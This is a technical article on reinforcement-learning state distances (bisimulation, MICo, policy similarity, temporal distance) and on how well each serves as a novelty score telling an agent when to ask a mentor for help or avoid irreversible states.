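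In the hallway, rewards run from −10 to 2, so the bound is 12 times larger, or $2400\delta$. Switching from always taking the main path to always taking the shortcut gives $\delta = 1$ and a bound of 2,400, but the actual change is 12, and no distance in this problem can exceed 120. Even at $\delta = 0.01$, the hole's distance changes by 0.12 while the bound is 24. To guarantee that no distance changes by more than 5, the designer would have to keep $\delta$ below about 0.002. In general, the bound is smaller than the largest possible distance only when $\delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99.

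A looser constant is a problem because $\delta$, a maximum over all states, is hard to keep small. If an agent always takes the action it rates highest, $\delta = 1$ as soon as that action changes in one state. Limiting how much a neural network's choices change on logged states also does not limit how much they change in unlogged states, which are the ones a novelty score is meant to detect.

The bound is more useful as a reason to update the policy slowly, which is how Kemertas and Jepson use it. They built small problems with 200 states that fall into 20 groups of equivalent states, and alternated between improving the policy and updating the metric. Restarting the metric from zero after each policy update worked with 28 rounds of the metric calculation each time, but failed with far fewer. Continuing from the previous metric worked even with far fewer rounds, and progress was only slightly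 slower. With full-sized policy steps, the grouping of states oscillated and never settled on the right 20 groups. With the smaller steps they tried, it reached the right groups or came close, although the smallest steps took longer to produce a good policy.

### Learning the distance from pairs of samples

The Wasserstein term is hard to estimate when an agent has only logged samples. Suppose a hallway has a forklift behind its doors half the time, and we compare it with an exact copy of itself. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of next states is 0, because the best plan pairs forklift with forklift. But if the robot draws one next state from each hallway independently, the draws differ half the time, and a forklift door is 10 from an ordinary one, so the average distance is 5. Castro avoided this problem in 2019 by assuming that each action has a single possible outcome, which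 makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the distance between the two next states.

Castro and colleagues changed the definition instead. Their MICo distance (for "matching under independent couplings") uses the average over independent draws as the second term:

$$U^\pi(s,s') = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(s')| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P^\pi(s),\; u' \sim P^\pi(s')}\big[U^\pi(u,u')\big]$$

Pairing next states at random is one of the transport plans that the Wasserstein distance minimizes over, and it seldom gives the smallest average distance. So $U^\pi$ is never smaller than $d^\pi$, and $|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s')| \le U^\pi(s,s')$ still holds. The MICo distance is also the far end of the range of Sinkhorn distances that Kemertas and Jepson studied, where the transport plan pairs next states independently.

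What the change buys is a familiar learning problem. Imagine a second decision process in which each state is a pair $(s,s')$ from the original one. The reward in a pair is $|r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(s')|$, and the two halves then move independently, each by its own transitions under $\pi$. The equation for $U^\pi$ is the ordinary equation for the value of a fixed policy in this paired process. Any method that learns values from samples therefore learns the distance as well. The simplest takes two recorded transitions, one from $s$ with reward $r$ and next state $u$, the other from $s'$ with reward $\tilde r$ and next state $u'$, and moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a target:

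$$U(s,s') \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, U(s,s') + \eta\, \big(|r - \tilde r| + \gamma\, U(u,u')\big)$$

Suppose the current distance estimate for the logged hallway and the forklift hallway is 4, both transitions gave a reward of 2, and the estimate for the two doors behind them is 10. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 4.5. Repeated updates move it toward 9.

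Castro and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to $U^\pi$ if every pair of states keeps being sampled, the step sizes shrink suitably, the samples come from $\pi$, and rewards depend on the state alone. The exact calculation also takes less computation than the original metric, because it involves no transport problem and no maximum over actions. With 1,000 states, one round takes on the order of $10^{12}$ operations, about a thousandth as many as the original metric.

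### Familiar states that are far from themselves

Random pairing has a side effect that matters a great deal for a novelty score. Consider a state with reward 0 that leads with equal chance to a state with reward 0 or a state with reward 1, after which nothing more happens. Compare it with itself. The immediate rewards agree. Two independent draws of the next state differ half the time, and when they differ the rewards are 1 apart. So

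$$U^\pi(s,s) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$$

Even after an agent has visited this state a million times, the state's distance to the log is still 0.45, so with a threshold of 0.4 the agent would ask for help on every visit. Castro and colleagues note that a state's distance to itself is zero only if everything that follows under $\pi$ is deterministic, and that this distance grows with the spread of what may follow.

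Suppose the forklift is behind the hallway doors 30% of the time and the robot has logged this hallway many times. Two independent draws disagree with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so the hallway's distance to itself is $0.9 \times 0.42 \times 10 = 3.78$. Its distance to an ordinary hallway is only $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 2.7$. The nearest logged state is therefore a different place, and a threshold of 2 always flags the hallway as unfamiliar.

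Castro and colleagues also define a reduced distance, which subtracts half of each state's distance to itself:

$$\Pi U^\pi(s,s') = U^\pi(s,s') - \tfrac12 U^\pi(s,s) - \tfrac12 U^\pi(s',s')$$

The reduced distance from any state to itself is 0, so familiar states with random outcomes are no longer flagged as unfamiliar. However, the reduced distance is not an upper bound on the difference between two states' values. In the paper's counterexample, one state gives a reward of 1 and then stays or moves on with equal chance, while the other never gives any reward. Their values differ by about 1.8, but the reduced distance between them is about 1.29.

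The 30% forklift shows the problem. Its hallway is worth 2.7 less than an ordinary one, but the reduced distance between them is only $2.7 - 1.89 = 0.81$. If the forklift is there with probability $q$, the loss of value is $9q$ and the reduced distance is $9q^2$. For a forklift that turns up one day in ten, the loss is 0.9 and the reduced distance is 0.09. The subtraction removes a larger share of the loss when the accident is rarer, and rare accidents are the ones a safety score most has to capture.

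Castro and colleagues checked how often the bound fails in practice, using randomly generated decision processes and 100 random policies for each. On average, the reduced distance stayed above the gap in values, and closer to it than either $U^\pi$ or the on-policy bisimulation metric. This supports using the reduced distance to shape an embedding, which was their purpose. But the bound can hold on average over all pairs of states and still fail for a pair that contains a rare hazard. A designer who needs the guarantee has to either keep $U^\pi$ and accept its false alarms, or go back to the on-policy bisimulation metric and solve its transport problem.

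### Averaging differences in place of comparing averages

On-policy distances can also miss differences between states because they compare average rewards, and different rewards can have the same average. Suppose the robot takes each path half the time, so its average reward in the logged hallway is 1.5. In a new hallway, the main path gives a reward of 13, and the shortcut has a hole and gives −10. The average is again 1.5, so the on-policy bisimulation metric and the MICo distance are both 0, although the robot falls into the hole on half its trips.

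Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the difference between averages with the average difference. They first define a distance $G$ between state-action pairs and then average it over the policy's choices in both states:

$$G\big((s,a),(s',b)\big) = |r(s,a) - r(s',b)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U(u,u')], \qquad U(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s),\; b \sim \pi(s')}\big[G\big((s,a),(s',b)\big)\big]$$

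They prove that $U$ bounds the gap in $V^\pi$ and that $G$ bounds the gap in the values of the two actions under $\pi$. For the hallway with the hidden hole, the four combinations of paths differ by 12, 11, 11 and 12, so the distance is their average, 11.5. Both hallways are worth 1.5 under the current policy, so by that measure the large distance is a false alarm. It is still useful, because a robot that later settles on the shortcut would lose 12 in the hallway with the hole.

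Zhang and colleagues' own illustration is less convincing. Two states each have one action that gives a reward of 0 and stays put, and another that gives a reward of 1 and leads to a third state, where the reward is always ½. The policy picks each action half the time. The older distance between the two states is 0. The new one is $4/((2-\gamma)(4-\gamma))$, or 1.17 at a discount of 0.9. (The paper prints half of this, because its appendix uses ½ where the stated reward is 1.) Zhang and colleagues take the positive number as proof that their distance distinguishes the two states. But the new distance from the first state to itself is also 1.17, because it now counts the randomness of the policy. Similarly, the plain logged hallway is at distance 0.5 from itself when the robot picks its path by coin toss.

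The reformulation is also closer to MICo than it looks. Castro and colleagues warned that their sampling rule is correct only if rewards depend on the state alone. If rewards depend on the action, as in the hallway, the rule averages $|r - \tilde r|$ over sampled actions, which is Zhang and colleagues' quantity. The reformulation doesn't help with a changing policy either. Under "always the main path", the hole in the shortcut is still at distance 0, and as the robot shifts to the shortcut, the distance is still $12p$.

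Zhang and colleagues also learn the weight $c$ on next states during training, with $1-c$ on rewards. They start $c$ at 0.5 and report that it rose on all nine tasks with one type of embedding distance but fell on some with another. This makes a novelty score harder to use, because its threshold would have to change along with $c$. The value bound is also lost whenever $c$ is below the discount, which was 0.99 in their experiments.

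The changes helped the agents learn. On nine simulated control tasks with camera images, MICo and a related method, SimSR, had each scored lower on seven tasks than the plain learning algorithm they were meant to improve. With the new definition, MICo beat that algorithm on eight tasks and SimSR on all nine. Each result averages only three runs, and the comparison measured the agent's performance without testing whether the distance recognises unfamiliar states.

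### A distance that no policy can change

The original metric's maximum over actions makes it independent of the policy, and the difficulty with it was the Wasserstein term. In 2023 Liao, Zhang and Yu, in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the maximum and took the independent draws from MICo:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(s,a),\; u' \sim P(s',a)}\big[D(u,u')\big] \Big)$$

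Here the paired process involves choosing the action that exposes the largest difference, and $D$ is the best value in that process. Q-learning, the standard way to learn best values from samples, therefore applies to pairs of states. In the hallway, the distances match the last row of the table throughout training, with the hole at 12.

Liao and colleagues object to policy-dependent distances for two reasons. Early in training, a poor policy may receive no reward in any state, so all average rewards are equal, every distance is 0 and no state counts as unfamiliar. Later, a policy that does well in one state and badly in another can make the distance between them large even if their best values are the same. They add that the argument that the maximum is too pessimistic rested on experiments in transferring policies between tasks, and that nobody had shown this pessimism to hurt an agent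 that is still learning.

Their distance also has a version for state-action pairs, which is the expression inside the maximum with the action chosen separately for each state. It bounds the gap between the best values obtainable after the two actions, so the score can differ by action. Taking the shortcut in the hallway with the hole is 12 from taking it in the logged hallway, but taking the main path is 0 from taking the main path in the logged one. The robot could continue on the main path and ask only if it wanted the shortcut. If the policy changes, the robot looks up a different action, and the distances don't change. The distance is still pessimistic after the first step, because the expectation inside it takes the worst action at every following state.

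A state with random transitions still has a nonzero distance to itself, because the two next states are drawn independently. Liao and colleagues prove that the distance is a proper pseudometric only when transitions are deterministic. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, add another problem because they can't all be listed to find the maximum. Liao and colleagues therefore train a second network to search for the action that separates two states most. If the search misses that action, the distance comes out too small, which is dangerous for a novelty score because an unfamiliar state can then look familiar.

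On eight simulated control tasks with ten runs each, their method did better overall than MICo, two versions of a method built on the on-policy bisimulation metric, and the plain algorithm without any distance. The lead was clear with plain backgrounds and narrower when videos of driving cars played behind the robot. MICo brought no obvious gain over the plain algorithm, and the two on-policy bisimulation methods mostly did worse than the plain algorithm. As with the 2025 results, these scores measure task performance, not novelty detection.

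### Choosing for an agent that is still learning

If the policy is frozen before the agent starts work, the on-policy distance is the natural choice, because it bounds differences in value under that policy and doesn't depend on paths the agent never takes. If the policy may still change, there are three ways to proceed.

The designer can recompute the distance after every policy update. Kemertas and Jepson found that starting from the previous distance keeps the computation manageable when policy steps are small. The designer also has to recompute the scores of all states that someone has already cleared, and suspend those clearances until that is done. Castro's 2019 sampling rule needs a full restart because it can only raise an estimate. If the policy switches from the main path to the shortcut, the score of the hole in the main path should drop from 11 to 0, but without a restart the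 rule would leave it at 11.

The designer can instead take the largest on-policy distance over a set of policies, for example the current one and those that training might plausibly reach. With "always the main path" and "always the shortcut" in the set, this distance flags both holes from the start. The computation grows with the number of policies, and the distance guarantees nothing for a policy outside the set, even one that follows one listed policy in some rooms and another in the rest. Letting the two states take different actions in the maximum would cover all policies, but Liao and colleagues consider this variant and reject it as too loose. Under this variant, the logged hallway is at distance 1 from itself, because one copy of the robot may take the main path and the other the shortcut. If the robot walked such hallways endlessly, this would add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, more than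 the 9 that separates the forklift hallway from the logged one in the table.

Returning to the maximum over a shared action causes false alarms, such as one for a hole in a path the robot never uses. It still seems the better default for an agent that is learning, because a change of policy cannot turn a cleared state into a missed hazard. But it again misses cases that on-policy distances were meant to catch, since the repainted hallway is at distance 0 from the original even though the robot avoids the shortcut there. A designer can catch many of these cases by also comparing the action the policy picks in the new state with the one it picks at the nearest logged state. If the actions match, and that action was the best one in the logged state, the loss is at most twice the distance. In the repainted hallway the actions differ, so the robot should ask.

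## Comparing states by the actions they call for

A designer can supplement a reward-based distance by checking whether a policy picks the same action in both states. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) defines a distance from actions alone. Under its policy similarity metric, two states are close if their best actions match now and in the steps that follow, regardless of which actions the agent picks.

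### Right actions, now and later

Write $\pi^*(s)$ for the best policy's choice in $s$ and $P^*(s)$ for the distribution of next states when the agent follows it. The metric solves

$$d^*(s,s') = \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(s), \pi^*(s')\big) + \gamma\, W_{d^*}\big(P^*(s), P^*(s')\big)$$

TV is the total variation between the two choices. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Agarwal and colleagues instead use the absolute difference between the average actions. The equation is the same as for the on-policy bisimulation metric, with the difference in rewards replaced by a difference in actions. It has a single solution for the same reason, and with total variation no distance can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

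In the hallway, the right action is to take the shortcut, except at the hole, where it is to take the main path. At every door, the right action is to go through, so the later steps add nothing to the distance.

| New state | Right action | Policy similarity distance | Bisimulation distance | Fall in best value | Loss from copying the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
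| Vase | shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, in reward |
| Hole | main path | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Forklift | shortcut | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

With any threshold from 0 to just under 1, the robot stops at the hole and nowhere else. The distance is zero exactly where copying the shortcut loses no reward. Beside the vase, the shortcut is right only because the rewards don't depend on the vase. If the right actions came from a person who walks around vases, the distance there would be 1 too.

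Agarwal and colleagues left rewards out of their policy similarity distance because two states can call for the same actions but give very different rewards. In their example, two corridors each require the same two moves in the same order, and a wrong move earns no reward. Suppose each correct move earns 1 in the first corridor and 3 in the second. At a discount of 0.9, the bisimulation distance between the two starting points is 3.8, but the distance from the first start to the second position in the other corridor is only 3. An agent that copied the action from the nearest state by this distance would make the wrong move. The policy similarity distance between the two starts is 0.

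However, the metric treats all wrong actions alike. If the shortcut in some hallway gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 2, the main path would become the right action by a margin of only 0.01, but the distance would be 1, the same as for the hole.

This limit also applies to the metric's guarantee. Suppose an agent moves to a new environment and in every state copies the best action from the nearest state in the old one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the discounted sum of its disagreements with the best policy is at most

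$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, d^*(\tilde x, y)$$

where $y$ is the state it starts from and $\tilde x$ the nearest old state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 19. The sum can never exceed 10 anyway, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. If every state has one right action and one outcome, a disagreement $t$ steps ahead adds $0.9^t$ to the distance, so the right actions have to agree for at least the next seven steps. At distance 0 the copied policy is optimal. The bound counts wrong actions and not their cost, so a designer who wants a limit on lost value has to multiply it by the most that one wrong action can cost, which in the hallway is 11.

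### Computing it from recordings

The metric is much easier to compute than the original bisimulation metric. If actions have only one outcome, the Wasserstein term is just the distance between the two next states. The designer then needs one recording of a good policy in each environment, and can work backwards from the end, where the distance is 0:

$$d^*(x_i, y_j) = \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(x_i), \pi^*(y_j)\big) + \gamma\, d^*(x_{i+1}, y_{j+1})$$

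Two recordings of 50 steps require 2,500 such updates, one for each pair of states. In a game where the player runs right and has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment, one player might be three steps from the take-off point and another five. Their right actions differ when the first has to jump and again when the second does, so at a discount of 0.9 the distance is $0.9^3 + 0.9^5 \approx 1.32$. The distance is 0 for two players equally far from their obstacles, wherever the obstacles stand. Agarwal and colleagues left approximating the distance in environments with random outcomes to future work.

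To use the metric on camera images, they trained an encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matched inputs together and pushes the others apart. They first turn the distance into a similarity $\Gamma = e^{-d^*/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how fast similarity falls off. For each state $y$ in a recording from one training environment, the match is the most similar state $\tilde x$ in a recording from another. The remaining states $x'$ of that second recording serve as contrasts. The loss is

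$$-\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde x,y)\, e^{\lambda c(\tilde x,y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde x,y)\, e^{\lambda c(\tilde x,y)} + \sum_{x' \neq \tilde x} \big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\, e^{\lambda c(x',y)}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to it. The weight $1-\Gamma$ determines how hard a contrast state is pushed away. With $\beta = 1$, a state at distance 1.32 gets a weight of 0.73 and a state at distance 0 gets none, so training doesn't separate states that call for the same behaviour. The agent learns its policy through the same encoder at the same time.

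The loss trains the encoder to place matching states at small angles, but it doesn't make the angle equal to the distance. A novelty threshold of just under 1 is natural for the metric but has no counterpart in the embedding, so the designer has to find a new one.

### The jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the jumping game, with images as input. Combining 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights gave 286 tasks. The agent trained on 18 of them by imitating the best action sequences, then attempted the other 268 without further learning. Each training recording contains a single jump, so the agent saw 18 examples of jumping.

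The training tasks were arranged in three ways. The "wide" arrangement mostly requires interpolation between training tasks, the "narrow" one requires extrapolation, and the third is random. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. "Augmentation" means that the training images were also altered at random to teach the agent to ignore such changes.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
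|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Copying by bisimulation distance | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Augmentation alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Augmentation and on-policy bisimulation embeddings | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Augmentation and policy similarity embeddings | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Copying by bisimulation distance lost on two of the three arrangements, even though it had the unfair advantage of using the true rewards and transitions of the test tasks. The bisimulation embeddings also made augmentation worse. Agarwal and colleagues explain that these embeddings group states by the number of steps from the start, but states at the same step call for different actions whenever their obstacles are in different places.

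The metric helped only when combined with contrastive training. When the researchers kept the metric but trained the encoder with a simpler loss, which fits distances between embeddings directly, the agent solved only 17.5% of the wide tasks, far below augmentation alone. Contrastive training with the bisimulation distance in place of the metric reached 23.1%.

In another variant, closer to the repainted walls, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Augmentation did harm here because it taught the agent to ignore colour. The policy similarity embeddings did better because the two colours call for different actions, so the metric keeps them apart. In the original game the same metric gives colour no weight, and nobody has to specify which case applies.

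The recordings need not come from a perfect policy. The embeddings worked almost as well when the distances came from a policy that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time, and failed only when it chose at random. On six simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, no optimal policy was available, so the distances came from a learned one. Scores on unseen videos still rose, for example from 549 to 789 for a walking robot. Part of that gain came from the extra training used to learn the policy. Compared with an agent that started from the same policy, the score rose from 709 to 829.

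These 2021 results measure how many new tasks an agent can solve, not whether it can detect that a task is new.

Robot researchers have since adopted the idea of grouping situations by action sequence. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists this as one of five uses of contrastive learning in the field, with *CLASS* (2025) as its example. The survey describes the training as contrasting correct action trajectories with incorrect ones.

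*Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, instead uses a loss that pulls the representations of two situations together if the robot's body is in a similar position in both. A robot can stand in the same pose in front of a hole as in front of sound floor, so this distance alone would not distinguish the two. But the robot can measure its joint positions even in places it has never been, where nobody can record the right action in advance.

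### What a mentor could add

The forklift lowers the best value by 9, but the policy similarity metric still puts its hallway at distance 0. This can be the right result for an agent deciding whether to ask a mentor. A mentor choosing between the same two paths would also take the shortcut and end up with −7, so asking would take up the mentor's time without changing the outcome.

This changes if the mentor can do something the robot can't. Suppose waiting is a third action that earns 0 and avoids the forklift. Waiting is then best in the forklift hallway, while the shortcut remains best in the logged one, so the distance between them becomes 1. The hole's distance stays at 1, because the main path still beats waiting there. The designer should therefore include every action a helper might take, such as stopping or phoning the driver. If the list contains only the robot's ordinary actions,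 the metric cannot flag a situation in which all of them are bad.

The metric's later terms matter when help is slow. A robot that gets an answer at once could ignore them and ask only when the present actions differ. If the mentor needs three steps to arrive, the robot must ask about disagreements up to three steps ahead, which requires a threshold below $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

### The assumption behind the guarantees for asking

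Proofs that an agent can stay safe by asking for help rest on the local generalization condition, under which copying a mentor's action from a nearby state loses at most $L$ times the distance. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell use it to prove the following. Suppose the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, the class is simple enough to learn (in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension), and the environment does not concentrate new states too heavily in a few spots. Let a state have $n$ coordinates and let the agent act for $T$ steps. Then, up to constants and a logarithm, the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe exceeds the agent's by at most

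$$L\, T^{-1/(2n+1)}$$

and the number of requests grows no faster than $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. As $T$ grows, the total gap goes to zero and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. The mentor need not be optimal, since the theorem only compares the agent with the mentor.

They also prove that some such assumption is necessary. Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, the mentor acts differently only inside one short interval, and any mismatch is fatal. An agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps will probably never ask inside the interval, but sooner or later it will have to act there. As $T$ grows, the gap between mentor and agent goes to 1. Local generalization is not sufficient by itself. If the mentor's policy can switch back and forth over ever narrower intervals, each wrong guess does little harm, but the harm adds up and the gap again goes to 1.

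The policy similarity metric satisfies the assumption in every problem, provided that the right actions are the mentor's. If the mentor acts the same way in two states, copying loses nothing and the left side of the condition is 0. If the mentor acts differently, the distance is at least 1 and the loss, a difference between two probabilities, is at most 1, so $L = 1$ always works. If the loss is measured in reward, the constant is the largest loss that a wrong action can cause, which is 11 in the hallway. For the bisimulation metric the constant was 2. Plaut, Zhu and Russell have a matching result, in which local generalization holds with constant $2L$ if survival chances change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the mentor is optimal.

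In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee from survival to reward. They split the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor into two parts, one from reaching worse states and one from acting worse in the states it reaches. An agent that reliably avoids irreparable errors keeps both small. The total shortfall and the number of requests each grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

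That exponent is barely below 1 when states have many coordinates. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent may have to ask on about 3% of them with one coordinate, 53% with ten and 99% with an embedding of 512 numbers. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use and suggests that starting from a log could improve the bounds considerably.

With a perfect action-based distance, the state's coordinates would not matter. Suppose the agent used only the first term of the metric and followed the rule of Plaut and colleagues, acting if some remembered case with the proposed action is close enough and otherwise asking the mentor. Apart from the first time it proposed each action, it would ask exactly when its proposal was wrong. But to compute that distance, it would have to know what the mentor would do in the current state, which is what it would be asking.

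### The right action is missing where the agent needs it

Agarwal and colleagues also call their copying scheme impractical, because it requires the best policy for the unseen environment. They compute the metric only between training environments, where good recordings exist, and rely on the encoder to extend it to new ones. In the narrow arrangement of the jumping task, the agent succeeded only near the training tasks, even with augmentation. An embedding with this limitation is a weak basis for judging whether a state is unfamiliar.

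The agent could instead fill in the missing action with its own choice. The robot's network picks the shortcut at the hole, as it does in the logged hallway, so the distance between the two states is 0. The tolerance for bad policies in the jumping task does not apply here, because a policy that errs at random 40% of the time still favours the right action in every state, while the robot at the hole favours the wrong one every time.

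More careful learning cannot always recover the right action either. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear work surface and then finds a vase there. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

The same agenda reports a newer test in CoinRun, the game in which the agent had learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. This time, once the agent asked for help, the mentor took over for the rest of the episode. An ensemble and two anomaly detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability did better, so the agent's uncertainty about its own action was somewhat informative. An even cruder rule, asking with a fixed probability at every step, also did well. Plaut attributes this rule's success to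 the fact that running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so an agent can safely wander for a while before asking. Neither rule would help much at the hole, because the robot is confident and its first step does the damage.

If no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses in each situation between following its baseline policy and doing nothing. It learns by acting only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations close enough to familiar ones. Its average loss compared with the best choices goes to zero if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A robot walking down a hallway doesn't meet that condition, because each step determines what it encounters next.

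## Comparing states by how many steps apart they are

A log records the order in which states occurred, even if it has no rewards or labels for the right actions. An agent can use that order to learn the temporal distance, the number of steps it needs to get from one state to another.

This distance can depend on direction. The bisimulation and policy similarity metrics give the same number from $s$ to $s'$ as from $s'$ to $s$, but a robot that falls into a pit in one step may never climb out. A distance that may differ in this way is called a quasimetric. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality

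$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

because going through $y$ is one way of getting from $x$ to $z$.

### A wall and a pit

A robot moves half a metre per step. The first new state is 1 metre from a logged spot, but on the other side of a wall that ends 3 metres away. To get there from the logged spot, the robot walks 3 metres along the wall, 1 metre across and 3 metres back, which takes 14 steps. The second new state is in a pit next to another logged spot, which the robot cannot get out of once it is in. The third is the top of a slide, where someone has put the robot down. The slide ends one step from a logged spot, but the robot cannot climb it.

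Since direction matters, the log gives two novelty scores, the steps from the log and the steps back to it:

$$n_{\text{from}}(s) = \min_{s' \in D} d(s', s), \qquad n_{\text{back}}(s) = \min_{s' \in D} d(s, s')$$

| New state | Straight-line distance | Steps from the log | Steps back to the log | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the wall | 1 m | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Pit | 0.5 m | 1 | infinite | infinite |
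| Top of the slide | 2 m | infinite | 1 | infinite |

Straight-line distance and steps from the log both make the pit the most familiar of the three states, although it is the only one that does lasting harm. Counting steps back to the log, with a threshold of 50, flags only the pit. The maximum of the two step counts also flags the pit, but no threshold on it can separate the pit from the slide.

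An agent that must avoid irreversible harm should therefore measure how many steps it takes to get from a state back to the logged states. Using the larger of the distances out and back makes sense if the designer also distrusts the agent's learned actions far from the log. Even then, two separate thresholds work better than one, with a loose limit on the distance out and a strict limit on the distance back.

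If rewards are never negative, the two scores also bound the value of the new state $s$ from below and above. A robot that can return to a logged state $l$ in $H$ steps can then act optimally from there, so $V^*(s) \ge \gamma^H V^*(l)$. For example, if $l$ is worth 2 and is 4 steps away, the new state is worth at least 1.31 at a discount of 0.9. If instead the robot can get from $l$ to $s$ in $H$ steps, the same argument gives $V^*(s) \le V^*(l)/\gamma^H$. Neither inequality limits the loss from repeating the logged action in the new state.

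The number of steps back to the log also gives less warning than the number of steps from it. By the triangle inequality, steps from the log can rise by at most 1 with each step the robot takes, so a robot leaving the log must take more than five steps to pass a threshold of 5. Steps back can jump from 0 to infinity in a single step. A robot that scores only its present state would detect the pit only after falling in, so it has to score each action before taking it. This requires a distance from a state and action together. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines one.

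If even one logged run ended in the pit, the log contains the pit and all three scores are 0 there. The designer should still use that run to train the distance, since it shows how a fall happens, but should count the steps back only to logged states known to be safe.

### A classifier for what is within reach

A simple learned version of step distance only predicts whether one state is near another. Savinov et al. (2018) built one in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* to reward agents for finding new places in 3D mazes. They paired images an agent had seen, labelling pairs at most $k$ steps apart "reachable" and pairs more than a fixed multiple of $k$ steps apart "not reachable". They left out the pairs in between to keep the two groups distinct. One network embeds the images, and a second, the comparator, takes two embeddings and estimates the probability that the images are within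 $k$ steps of each other.

During play, the agent keeps up to 200 embeddings from the current episode in memory. It compares each new image with all of them and receives the bonus

$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

where $C$ summarises the 200 probabilities, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ is 0.5 for episodes of fixed length. The state counts as new if $b$ is above zero, and only then does its embedding enter the memory. If every image went in, the agent could always reach the present image from the previous one and nothing would ever be new.

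Savinov and colleagues set $C$ to the 90th percentile of the probabilities, so a state is familiar only if about 20 of the 200 memories appear to be within reach. Using the highest probability would give the nearest-neighbour rule, but the comparator was wrong on about 7% of held-out pairs, and one wrong "reachable" among 200 comparisons would make a new place look familiar. The 90th percentile works for a short episode but not for a log that covers a whole building, where hardly any state is within $k$ steps of a tenth of the records, so a robot with this rule would ask for help almost everywhere.

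In randomly generated mazes with distant goals, the agent scored 24.7 on average, against 8.6 without a bonus and 11.2 for a rival method that rewarded the agent for observations it failed to predict. When the researchers trained the classifier alongside the agent, on the agent's own play, the score rose to 40.5. With no task reward, the agent's coverage of the maze was 475, against 72 for the rival method and 191 without a bonus. The agent trained with the rival method kept firing its gun until it ran out of ammunition. Under the reachability rule, the image after a shot is one step from the image before it, so shooting earns no bonus.

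For the same reason, the classifier should be protected from random changes in the image, and it largely is. On an easier version of the task, when fresh noise filled a quarter of the screen at every step, the score of the agent with the bonus fell from 26.2 to 18.7, while the score of the agent without it fell from 27.0 to 11.6.

A robot that must decide when to ask for help would face two problems with this classifier. The training labels depend on how far apart two images are, not on which came first, so the edge and the pit count as reachable from each other. The classifier may also fail in a new place. When Savinov and colleagues trained one in a single room with fixed wall textures, coverage in the mazes was only 43, far below that of the agent with no bonus. For exploring, $k$ mattered little, with coverage between 378 and 475 as $k$ went from 2 to 10, but a robot that defers would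 use $k$ as its threshold for stopping.

### Distances from contrastive learning

The classifier cannot distinguish a spot 14 steps away from one 140 steps away. To get a full distance, one first has to say what the number of steps means when transitions are random. Myers and colleagues point out that simple definitions based on the hitting time, the moment of first arrival, break down in that case, and they propose a successor distance built from probabilities. Let $p_\gamma(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an agent starting in $x$ is in $y$ when it stops, if it stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. For a fixed policy, the distance is

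$$d(x,y) = \log \frac{p_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma(y \mid x)} = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{H(x,y)}\right]$$

where $H(x,y)$ is the hitting time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the second equality in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*. If the trip always takes $H$ steps, the distance is $H\log(1/\gamma)$, so dividing by $\log(1/\gamma)$ turns it back into steps. If the agent never arrives, the distance is infinite. Myers and colleagues take the smallest value over all policies and prove that the result obeys the triangle inequality even with random transitions.

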